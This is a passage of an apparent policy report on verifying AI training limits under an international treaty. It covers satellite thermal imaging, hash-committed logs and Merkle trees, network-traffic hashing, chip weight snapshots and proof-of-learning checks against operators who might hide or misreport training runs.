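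The British company SatVu offers something similar from orbit. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company's images show when a data center starts up and how its heat shifts with the workload. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where warm spots mark the substations and cooling units in use. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes newer SatVu images, released in May 2026, that the company says show an Indian refinery working below capacity.

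None of these accounts compares the thermal readings with a data center's measured load, so they don't show how small a change an analyst could detect. The closest quantitative test is Sobecki (2023), *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images*, which estimated heat output from ordinary pictures of the vapor plumes above cooling towers. It reported an average error of 6% to 12%, depending on the weather data. That would be precise enough to notice a large training run, but many data centers have no cooling towers, and plumes are often invisible in warm, dry air.

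A University of Cambridge study found that land around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by about 2°C on average, with effects up to 10 kilometers away (Fortune, 2026). This appears to show that even coarse thermal archives reveal data centers, but the pixels were 500 meters wide, most of the sites were around 10 to 20 MW, and the analysis only implicitly attributed the warming to waste heat (Uptime Institute, 2026).

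Waste heat probably doesn't explain warming that far away. 15 MW spread over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometers is about 0.05 watts per square meter, thousands of times less than midday sunlight. Replacing fields with roofs and roads probably explains much more of the change. The buildings would have that effect even if every chip were switched off, so the study provides little evidence about whether an inspector could detect a training run.

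### Reconstructing a three-month run

Suppose an inspector suspects that a known site trained a model over 90 days last year. The table shows how many images she could expect if clouds hide the site half the time, and the chance of at least one clear image of a two-day run. The calculations assume that the weather on each pass is independent, though cloudy days tend to cluster. The monthly order is also an assumption.

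| Images | Passes in 90 days | Clear images | Chance of a clear image of a two-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, daily | 90 | 45 | 75% |
| Sentinel-2 | 18 | 9 | 20% |
| Landsat thermal | 11 | 5 or 6 | 13% |
| High-resolution, ordered monthly | 3 | 1 or 2 | 3% |

In a rainy season with 80% cloud, Landsat would provide about two clear images of the 90-day run, with a 9% chance of none. The most frequent images are also too coarse to show fans. SatVu can't supply images of a run in 2024 or 2025, because its first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in late 2023 and HotSat-2 didn't launch until March 30, 2026. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that the company had no satellite in orbit when it released the Rockdale picture.

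Landsat's timing also limits the thermal evidence. The satellite passes in mid-morning, when the sun has already warmed the roofs, and takes night images mostly on request. Journalists who used its thermal data to study a 12 MW data center explained in an article published by the Pulitzer Center that the readings also depend on the season, the vegetation and the type of ground. An inspector would therefore compare the site with similar buildings nearby on the same morning.

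As a rough calculation, suppose cooling units fill a fifth of a 100-meter Landsat pixel, and their surfaces are 10°C warmer at the site's usual load than when they are off. The pixel as a whole is then about 2°C warmer. A run that raises the load by 19%, like the one in the electricity example, adds at most another 0.4°C. Moisture in the air can easily make Landsat's surface temperatures wrong by a degree or more. Five or six images might show that an idle site had started up, but they wouldn't reliably show the extra 19%.

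Even that estimate may be generous. The heat a cooling unit removes depends on how much air it moves as well as how much the air warms up, so if the fans speed up to match the load, the unit may get hardly any warmer. Finer images could help at sites that switch whole cooling units on and off, because an analyst could count the ones in use. At 3.5 meters per pixel, an increase from 80 warm units to 95 might be visible.

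The operator can also plan around civilian satellites, whose orbits are public. Pausing a run for an hour at each Landsat pass would take up about 0.5% of its time, and an hour's pause every day about 4%. Hiding from all satellites would be harder, because governments have their own and commercial ones can point their cameras sideways at short notice.

If the operator says the site was idle or unfinished during the months in question, one clear image from that time of spinning fans or warm cooling units is strong evidence against the claim. But images can't contradict a claim that the site was busy with customers' queries.

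An agreement could therefore require operators to put all switched-off chips in separate buildings with their own cooling. Satellite images could then show whether those buildings stayed cold between visits. The Red Oak flight suggests that this would work for neighboring units of 52 MW, at least from a drone's height.

### Small and hidden sites

An operator could avoid all this by training at a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, a data center usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s with their cooling fit in a 12-meter container.

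The 10 MW figure depends on one test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier detected every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses don't establish a lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But even a 10 MW site could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about three days.

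The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't completely rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, though it would be difficult to hide. Sales records set a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. They expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners.

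The sea would hide the heat well. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW at a depth of about 35 meters. The warming at the surface is roughly

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide would warm the sea by 0.3°C in a current of 0.17 meters per second, if the warm water mixes through the top 10 meters. Coastal currents are usually faster, and sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so the warming would be hard to distinguish from natural variation. In very calm water, even 150 MW spread over 300 meters could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a violator would avoid sheltered bays and lakes. HotSat-2 takes sharper images, but they don't make the warming easy to identify, because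 its camera lacks the pair of infrared bands that other satellites use to correct sea temperatures for water vapor.

Satellites have a better chance of detecting the cluster while it is being built. The study estimates that only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a cluster needs. Radar satellites can follow these ships through cloud and at night, even if they turn off their tracking transmitters. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which would bring ships back to the same spot. The study concludes that a violator would find it easier to hide a cluster in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

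An AI agreement could forbid operators to cover cooling equipment or disguise substations, much as New START prohibited each side from using concealment measures that would impede verification by the other's satellites. Such a ban wouldn't reveal a data center in a mine. But if a whistleblower identified the mine in 2030, inspectors could look up archived images from 2027 to see when the power lines and cooling equipment arrived.

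## Records committed to inspectors before they can be rewritten

An operator can't rewrite an image in a foreign company's archive, but the image shows very little of what the chips did. The operator can rewrite all of its own logs, which are far more detailed. Hash commitments let inspectors detect any later changes to the logs while keeping their contents secret.

### What a hash does

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same record always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different hash.

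Inspectors need a hash for which nobody can find two different records with the same value. Someone who found such a pair could lodge the hash of one record and later produce the other. With a hash of n bits, finding a pair by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites bitcoin-mining chips that compute 200 trillion hashes a second. A million such chips would need about 50 billion years to find a pair at 256 bits, while one chip would need about a day at 128 bits.

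The operator needs the hash not to reveal the record. Nobody can calculate a record from its hash, but they may be able to guess it. If a log entry is just the word "training" or "inference", an inspector can hash both words and see which matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one mining chip could recover almost any meaningful text of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep the number with the entry.

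### From a million entries to 32 bytes

The simplest way to commit to a whole log is a hash chain. Each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it:

hash of step j = H(hash of step j − 1, followed by entry j)

Here H is the hash function. If the operator alters entry 500, the hash at step 500 changes, and so does every later one. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different logs can end in the same hash only if someone has found two inputs with the same hash. The proof finds such a pair by working backward from the shared final hash to the last step where the inputs to H differ.

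To check one entry in a chain, the inspector has to recompute every step after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It then hashes those two results together to get a single hash, called the root, which it sends to the inspector.

To prove later that D was in the log, the operator gives the inspector D, the hash of C and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes D, combines the result with the hash of C, combines that with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final result equals the root. She learns nothing about the contents of A, B or C.

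Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576. A site with a million log entries a day sends inspectors one 32-byte root each day, and can later prove any entry with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A year of daily roots takes less than 12 KB.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that the declaring party sign each commitment and include a hash of the previous one, which ties it to all the earlier ones. The party would also include a random number that the inspectors have just supplied, which proves that it made the commitment after receiving the number. The inspectors can then tell that the commitment was made between when they supplied the number and when the commitment arrived, without relying on the operator's clock.

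Once the inspectors have the root, advance notice of a visit no longer helps the operator. The operator can still delete entries, and inspectors can't recover them from the hash, so the agreement has to penalize failure to produce them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, counts a missing or non-matching record as an outright failure. Since one corrupted bit is enough to cause a mismatch, honest operators would need several copies of every record.

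### Opening entries at random

Inspectors don't have to read the whole log. The formula for sampling drives works here too. If a share q of the entries are false and inspectors open k of them at random, the chance of opening at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share of false entries | 100 openings | 1,000 openings | 3,200 openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
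| 0.3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 27% |

The top two rows match the shares of chip-hours that a 10^24 FLOP run takes up over 90 days at sites with 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the log, so 3,200 openings work as well for a billion entries as for a million.

However, the formula counts entries rather than computation, which is what a training limit restricts. If one entry can describe a job on 40,000 chips, a single false entry in a million could hide a run at the draft treaty's ceiling, and opening 3,200 entries would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Every entry should therefore cover the same amount of work, such as one chip for one hour. A million entries a day then corresponds to a site with about 42,000 chips. On 40,000 Rubin chips, a run at the ceiling would take up about 174,000 entries, or 0.2% of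 the 90-day total. Opening about 1,500 entries at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run.

The inspector also has to recognize a false entry when she opens it, which may mean rerunning part of the job. If she recognizes only half of the false entries she opens, she has to open twice as many entries. The share of records an operator is allowed to lose must also be small, because an operator allowed to lose 0.2% of its entries could lose exactly the ones it needed to hide.

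Inspectors must choose the entries after the operator has lodged the root. But an inspector with a free choice might pick entries to learn about a particular customer or project. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to generate random numbers that neither side controls, and it would work here too. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them into one that determines the selection. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's.

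### A committed record can still be false

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed since the operator lodged it, but not that the record was true. If the operator labels a training run as inference before hashing the log, every entry will still match the commitment, including the false one.

Lodging roots more often gives the operator less time to rewrite its logs. With a daily root, it could finish a four-hour run and rewrite all the entries before committing to any of them, whereas hourly roots would commit it to at least three hours of entries while the run was still going. If a failure stopped the whole job at once, an operator lodging hourly roots would have less than an hour to make its logs fit a false explanation. A year of hourly roots takes up only 280 KB, so there is little reason to lodge them less often.

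Lodging records frequently protects much less against a lie planned in advance. A program that changes "training" to "inference" in every entry works just as well whether the operator lodges records hourly or daily. In that case, the commitment helps mainly because the operator can't revise the entries after learning which ones inspectors want to open or what other evidence they have.

### Entries for idle chips and empty map squares

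An operator could hide a training run by leaving it out of its records, and every remaining entry would still be true and open correctly. Philippe and colleagues faced the same problem in their 2019 proposal for declaring North Korea's nuclear sites.

The United States had asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear facilities and weapons, which could be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would first hand over only the root of a Merkle tree covering the full list, then reveal the sites one at a time as negotiations progressed.

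To make omissions visible, the researchers laid a grid over the map with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Each of the 151,200 points has its own entry in the tree, although the researchers expected only about 100 to 200 sites. Points without a site are marked as empty. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry was marked as empty, inspectors would have grounds for a special inspection.

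A data center could have a place in the tree for every chip and every hour, including the hours when a chip was idle. An inspector could then ask what chip 7,312 was doing at two o'clock on March 3, and the operator would have to produce the record it committed to in March. Fixed places also stop the operator from committing to two records for the same hour and later revealing whichever suits it, but they don't help with chips missing from the inspectors' list.

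Philippe and colleagues also nest commitments inside each entry, so a state can reveal what kind of site it has before revealing how many warheads are there. Similarly, an operator could reveal that a chip was serving customers, and reveal the code and data only if inspectors selected that hour for a closer check.

Arms control researchers have proposed several related schemes. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposes that states commit to their inventories before they are ready to disclose them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a state prove that its inventory obeys a treaty's rules without revealing the inventory. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute,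 UNIDIR, describes a scheme in which a state commits to a declaration of its missile silos, public random numbers select some of them, and the state displays those silos to satellites to show that they are empty.

These designs can be copied, but they are only proposals, so there is no record of how states behave under them. Once a state opens its entry for a missile silo, an inspector can check it by visiting the silo. A data center operator's entry describes computing that has already finished, so the inspector has to rerun the work or find another trace of it.

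### Hashing the network traffic

Log entries contain whatever the operator's software wrote. Cankaya and colleagues propose committing to the data on the site's cables instead. A device on every link between the cluster and the outside world would hash everything that enters or leaves and send inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stored the original data. If inspectors later picked a hash, the operator would take the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the hash and rerun the computation to see whether it gave the same output.

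Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The inspectors' own processor computes the hashes, and a glass splitter on its outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving the site. This matters because, according to *A system overview*, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states both trust and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips.

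The hashes alone don't show which file or query they belong to. In the working draft, the operator therefore supplies a list of what each range of hashes contains, and the secure facility checks the list whenever inspectors open part of it. The draft also suggests that the devices sign Merkle roots, so that the operator can't drop hashes unnoticed on their way to the inspectors.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough reruns match, the chips can't also have had time for hidden work. This holds only if inspectors know how fast the chips could have done the declared work. Compute accounting has the same unsolved problem.

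Inspectors would also learn little about training from traffic at the edge of the site, because a run can continue for weeks without sending much outside. They would learn more from the storage network, which carries datasets and checkpoints. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates the cost of monitoring each part of the network.

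| Where the devices sit | What they record | Estimated share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Queries, answers and other files entering or leaving | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Datasets, model weights and checkpoints | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Network between chips | Results that chips exchange during training | 0.2% to 1.5% |

The cost at the edge of the network would be $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips, even with 100 times the expected traffic. The traffic between chips is too heavy for the operator to store in full, so the devices would record random samples. They could still miss a training run if they monitored only the links between large groups of chips. Some groups of Google's chips contain more than 9,000, and one such group could complete a frontier training run without sending training traffic to another.

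Storing the traffic at the edge is affordable. In a pessimistic case, Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 chips answer queries at full speed all year and that the device hashes every token separately. The operator would have to store 1,260 PB of data on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The inspectors would receive 200 PB of hashes. Hashing many tokens together and storing the data more efficiently could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

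### What the hashing tests measured

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports July 2026 tests of whether a server with a 32-core processor could hash traffic arriving at 400 gigabits per second. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the server kept up using two kinds of keyed hash, which mix a secret key into the calculation. With BLAKE3, a function that needs no key, it kept up only when packets reached 9,000 bytes. No method kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. A specialized network processor from NVIDIA did worse, reaching about 162 gigabits per second.

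The keyed hashes don't fit easily into the design by Cankaya and colleagues, because the operator needs the key to check what the inspectors' device is sending. With some fast keyed hashes, including the AES-GMAC function that Amodo tested, anyone who knows the key can construct different data with the same hash, which a commitment should prevent.

Amodo also thinks that putting a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable where inspectors need to monitor more than 10,000 links, and it expects some plans to need custom or reconfigurable chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that SHA-3, which needs no key, could run at roughly 410 gigabits per second on about 13% of a $4,000 reconfigurable chip. Amodo hasn't yet tested this option.

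Nobody has built the complete system. Amodo is working on a pilot that combines network monitoring with reruns on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both its failures and its successes.

### Signatures that have to last for decades

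Inspectors may need to prove years later that a root came from the operator and not from them. A digital signature on the root, like the one proposed for chips' usage counters, normally proves this. But in the most common signature schemes, a large quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public one. Someone could then sign a false root and date it 2027, or the operator could disown a genuine one by calling it a forgery.

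In *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, Kao (2025) calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later". Kao, who works for a company with a platform for such evidence, notes that hospitals, banks and drug companies may have to keep their records for 10 to 30 years. The paper compares three remedies. An operator can sign each new record with both an old and a quantum-resistant scheme, so that a forger has to break both. It can sign old records again with the new scheme. Or it can put a batch of old records into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. A tree with 14 levels has room for thirty years of daily roots, so one new signature could protect them all.

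The last two remedies must be applied before anyone can forge the old signatures, because afterward nobody can tell which records are genuine. A simpler precaution is to give copies of each root to several governments, or to publish it, since the root reveals nothing about the log. A forged root would then not match the copies that others had held for years.

Choosing a quantum-resistant scheme has become less straightforward. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking problems based on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind the US signature standard ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that using the algorithm against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions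 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it has an advantage only on lattices far larger than those in the standards. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but doesn't yet know whether that will make the standards easier to break.

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Officials said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The government hasn't said which systems the weaknesses affect (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

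An agreement negotiated now should therefore not depend on a single signature scheme. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that users can replace one quickly. One of these schemes could be SLH-DSA, another US standard. Its security rests on hash functions, and inspectors already have to trust a hash function for the commitments themselves. Its signatures are large, up to about 50 KB each, but that hardly matters for one signature a day.

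Hash functions can fail too. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them does, and making new commitments if doubts arise. The operator would need the original records to make new commitments. Even without new commitments, an operator couldn't use the SHA-1 kind of attack to rewrite an honest old record, because the attacker has to prepare both versions before submitting the hash. Finding a second record that matches an existing 256-bit hash takes about 2^256 attempts by brute force, compared with about 2^128 to find any two records that match each other.

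## Weight snapshots recorded by the chips themselves

A hash commitment preserves whatever the operator's software wrote, even if the software mislabelled a training run as inference. Shavit's 2023 proposal was the first full design for making training leave a lasting trace. Rather than rely on the operator's software, it would have each AI chip record the weights in its own memory.

A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece, called a shard, which changes at every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly pause its work, copy the shard to the server for the operator to store, and compute a hash of it. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew when a snapshot was due could load other weights just before it.

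The firmware would save the hash in non-volatile memory that nothing else on the chip can write to. Or the chip could sign the hash, send it to a server that inspectors trust, and wait for a receipt before resuming work. Either way, the hash can last for years. As with a committed log, advance notice of a visit doesn't help the operator, and failing to produce the matching shard would count as a violation.

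A shard doesn't show how much training produced it, so the operator also has to keep a training transcript. This consists of the training program and its settings, the data in the order the program used it, and checkpoints saved along the way. The operator needs a transcript for every job on the monitored chips, because a shard from a small permitted run looks just like one from a forbidden run.

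Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register of serial numbers. They would examine the chips on site, or at a neutral location after the operator sends them there, checking each serial number, reading the hashes and looking for signs of tampering. Shavit considers this physical check necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, though doing so usually leaves visible damage. Inspectors would then ask for the transcript behind each hash and test whether following it produces the recorded shard.

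### How many chips to inspect

The number of chips that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

- p is the chance of detection that inspectors want.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the operator has.
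- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

A run of H FLOP needs at least H ÷ (aT) chips, so H ÷ (aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of the two is the chance that one inspected chip provides evidence, and the logarithms convert this into the number of chips that must be inspected. The factor Tm ÷ T divides the work among the periods that a long run spans.

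Snapshots taken before the run passed the limit aren't evidence of a violation. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because the second half of such a run leaves enough incriminating snapshots. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can halve H, which roughly doubles the number of chips they have to examine.

Shavit calculated the totals for runs spread over a year, assuming H100s working at peak speed, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a 90% chance of detection and a 30-day monitoring period.

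| Size of run | H100s needed for a one-year run | Chips inspected a year, out of 100,000 | Chips inspected a year, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

When the run uses only a small share of the chips, the number of inspections needed per year is about 2.4 times the number of such runs that all the chips could complete in a year. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run, so an operator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%. The interval between visits also has little effect on the number of inspections. For the run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, a single yearly visit would require about 2,800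 inspections instead of 2,980 spread over the year, although inspectors might discover the run many months later.

Most other traces miss fast runs, but snapshots make them easier to detect because they use more chips. Suppose an operator with 500,000 H100s uses 100,000 of them for a 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP, far above the permitted ceiling. At 0.1 snapshots a day, about 94% of the participating chips would hold an incriminating hash. An inspector who came months later would have a 90% chance of finding one by examining 11 chips. If the operator used all 500,000 chips and finished in six days, examining four would be enough.

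Frequent snapshots could slow training, because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one is frozen. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 100,000 chips would pause about every nine seconds. It would lose about 1% of its time if each pause lasted a tenth of a second, or 12% if each lasted a second. An agreement could reduce this loss by requiring snapshots a tenth as often on large clusters, but in the 29-day example, the inspector would have to examine about 45 chips instead of 11.

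### How many inspectors the world would need

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, especially if their government told them to. Shavit therefore also treats all the world's chips as belonging to a single operator. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would then have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

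That assumption amounts to 30 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, which differ in speed, so the table gives the number of inspectors for three possible average speeds.

| Average speed of the 20.2 million chips | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
| One and a half H100s | 2,300 | 230 | 23 |
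| Two H100s | 3,100 | 310 | 31 |

The 2023 estimate is therefore still reasonable for a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 would require five to eleven times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. The number of inspectors needed also grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity. If capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, a requirement of 230 inspectors would rise to roughly 1,400 to 2,500 within two years. The rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and it doesn't include the work of checking transcripts.

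### Retraining part of the run

Transcript checks build on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer hands over a transcript, and the verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints. Starting from the earlier checkpoint of a pair, the verifier repeats the training steps in between and compares the result with the later one. A common measure of the mismatch is

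error = distance between retrained and reported weights ÷ average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

Inspectors checking an agreement face a harder problem than people checking who trained a model. Someone falsely claiming another person's model would want to spend less than it originally cost to train, but a state hiding a violation knows the true training transcript and might pay twice the training cost for a convincing false one.

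The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much training the verifier must repeat to check a segment. In the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, hourly checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take up 9.7 PB. At the $45 per terabyte that Baker and colleagues assume, the drives would cost about $440,000, compared with roughly $140 million to rent the chips for the run. But repeating a single hour of training would occupy a separate cluster of 1,000 H100s for four days. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests that the operator repeat the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints much closer together. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the two would continue until a segment was short enough for the verifier to repeat on its own cluster.

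The operator wouldn't have to show anyone its data or weights. It would first hand over only hashes of the transcript and later load the real files onto a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster would compare the files with the hashes, run the tests and report only whether the transcript passed. Building a cluster that rival states both trust is still a "tall order," as Scher and Thiergart put it.

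### Why repeated training gives slightly different weights

Even an honest transcript may not reproduce exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1, but adding −65,504 and 1 and then 65,504 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Different chips add in different orders, and one small matrix calculation in the paper gives 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another. These differences accumulate over many steps, so the verifier has to tolerate some error, and a cheat could hide small changes within that tolerance.

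Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips order and round their sums, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. The program matched every value in multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. This method requires no change to the original run, but the verifier has to know which type of chip the operator used. All three generations are older than the Rubin chips now going into data centers, and matrix multiplication is only part of training.

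In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the training itself repeatable. They fixed the order of additions, the random numbers and the sequence of data, so that none of these depends on the hardware or the number of machines. This slows training somewhat. They then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and published its data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit.

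Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues have many volunteers check different steps. A company or military with secret data couldn't use volunteers, and a step of a trillion-weight model is too large for a consumer machine. Exact repetition would still help inspectors, because they would no longer have to allow for error.

### False transcripts and how to detect them

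*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers found ways to produce false proofs for the original proof-of-learning method with little computation. Some of these methods start from weights that only look random, and others invent or reorder data to steer training toward a chosen result.

Choi and colleagues prevent both by calculating the random seed from the data:

seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, hash of last item, a short random number)

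The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one data item changes both completely, so the operator can't adjust the data to suit weights it already has. This would also expose an operator that presented one long run as several short ones, because each short run would have to start from fresh random weights.

Their second defense uses a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. For any training item they calculate

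memorization = average error on data the model never saw − error on this item

In a genuine transcript, the model's memorization of a batch peaks at the first checkpoint after it trains on that batch. The researchers tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and confirmed the pattern in models with up to a billion. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training, so a verifier can test every segment and retrain only the suspicious ones.

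The test detected transcripts that joined two different runs, because the model had not memorized the earlier data. It also detected invented checkpoints meant to disguise the join. But it couldn't detect extra training on undeclared data, since the verifier doesn't know what data to test. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment, retraining that segment revealed the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to retrain.

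The methods can still miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. This would be serious under a rule about the content of training data, because a few items can be enough to teach a model hidden behavior. It matters much less under a FLOP ceiling, because so little extra training barely changes the total compute.

Under a ceiling, an operator may benefit from overstating how much training it did in a permitted run, because it can then use the spare chip-hours for something else. Choi and colleagues could detect a segment in which the program had skipped 5% of the data. But at a site with ten thousand H100s, 3% of the chip-hours over 90 days is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the test would have to detect smaller omissions.

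The operator could also falsify the training program. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but copies finished weights out of the supposed training data. They suggest requiring operators to separate the code that measures the model's error, the code that calculates adjustments and the code that applies them. A verifier could then replace the code that calculates adjustments with its own version and check that the result stays the same. The operator may also have too little computing power to prepare a false transcript if inspectors have accounted for its other chips.

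None of this proves that the method is secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one at a time. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Baker and colleagues think checking how the model generated the data might fill this gap. Until someone shows that it does, transcripts are better evidence of pre-training than of reinforcement learning.

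### Add-on processors and sealed logs

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight agreements and schemes in July 2026. Four include on-chip verification, four include proof of training, three include rerunning declared work, and two include all three methods. The largest change since 2023 is the idea of moving record-keeping from the AI chip to a separate processor.

In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a small, open-source processor that monitors an AI chip from inside the same sealed enclosure. The processor could save hashes of random memory snapshots, as in the original design, and could also log the programs the chip ran and its network traffic. Tampering with the enclosure would leave marks or, in stricter versions, disable the chip.

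The processor could keep this log at the site and release it only after an incident. Petrie and Aarne compare this arrangement to an aircraft's "black box". Another option is to open each log after a fixed delay, when its secrets have lost some of their value. Companies would accept either option more readily than routine searches.

Unlike an aircraft crash, a secret training run may cause no visible incident for years. To deter violations, an agreement would therefore have to let inspectors open some logs at random, or whenever other evidence contradicts a declaration.

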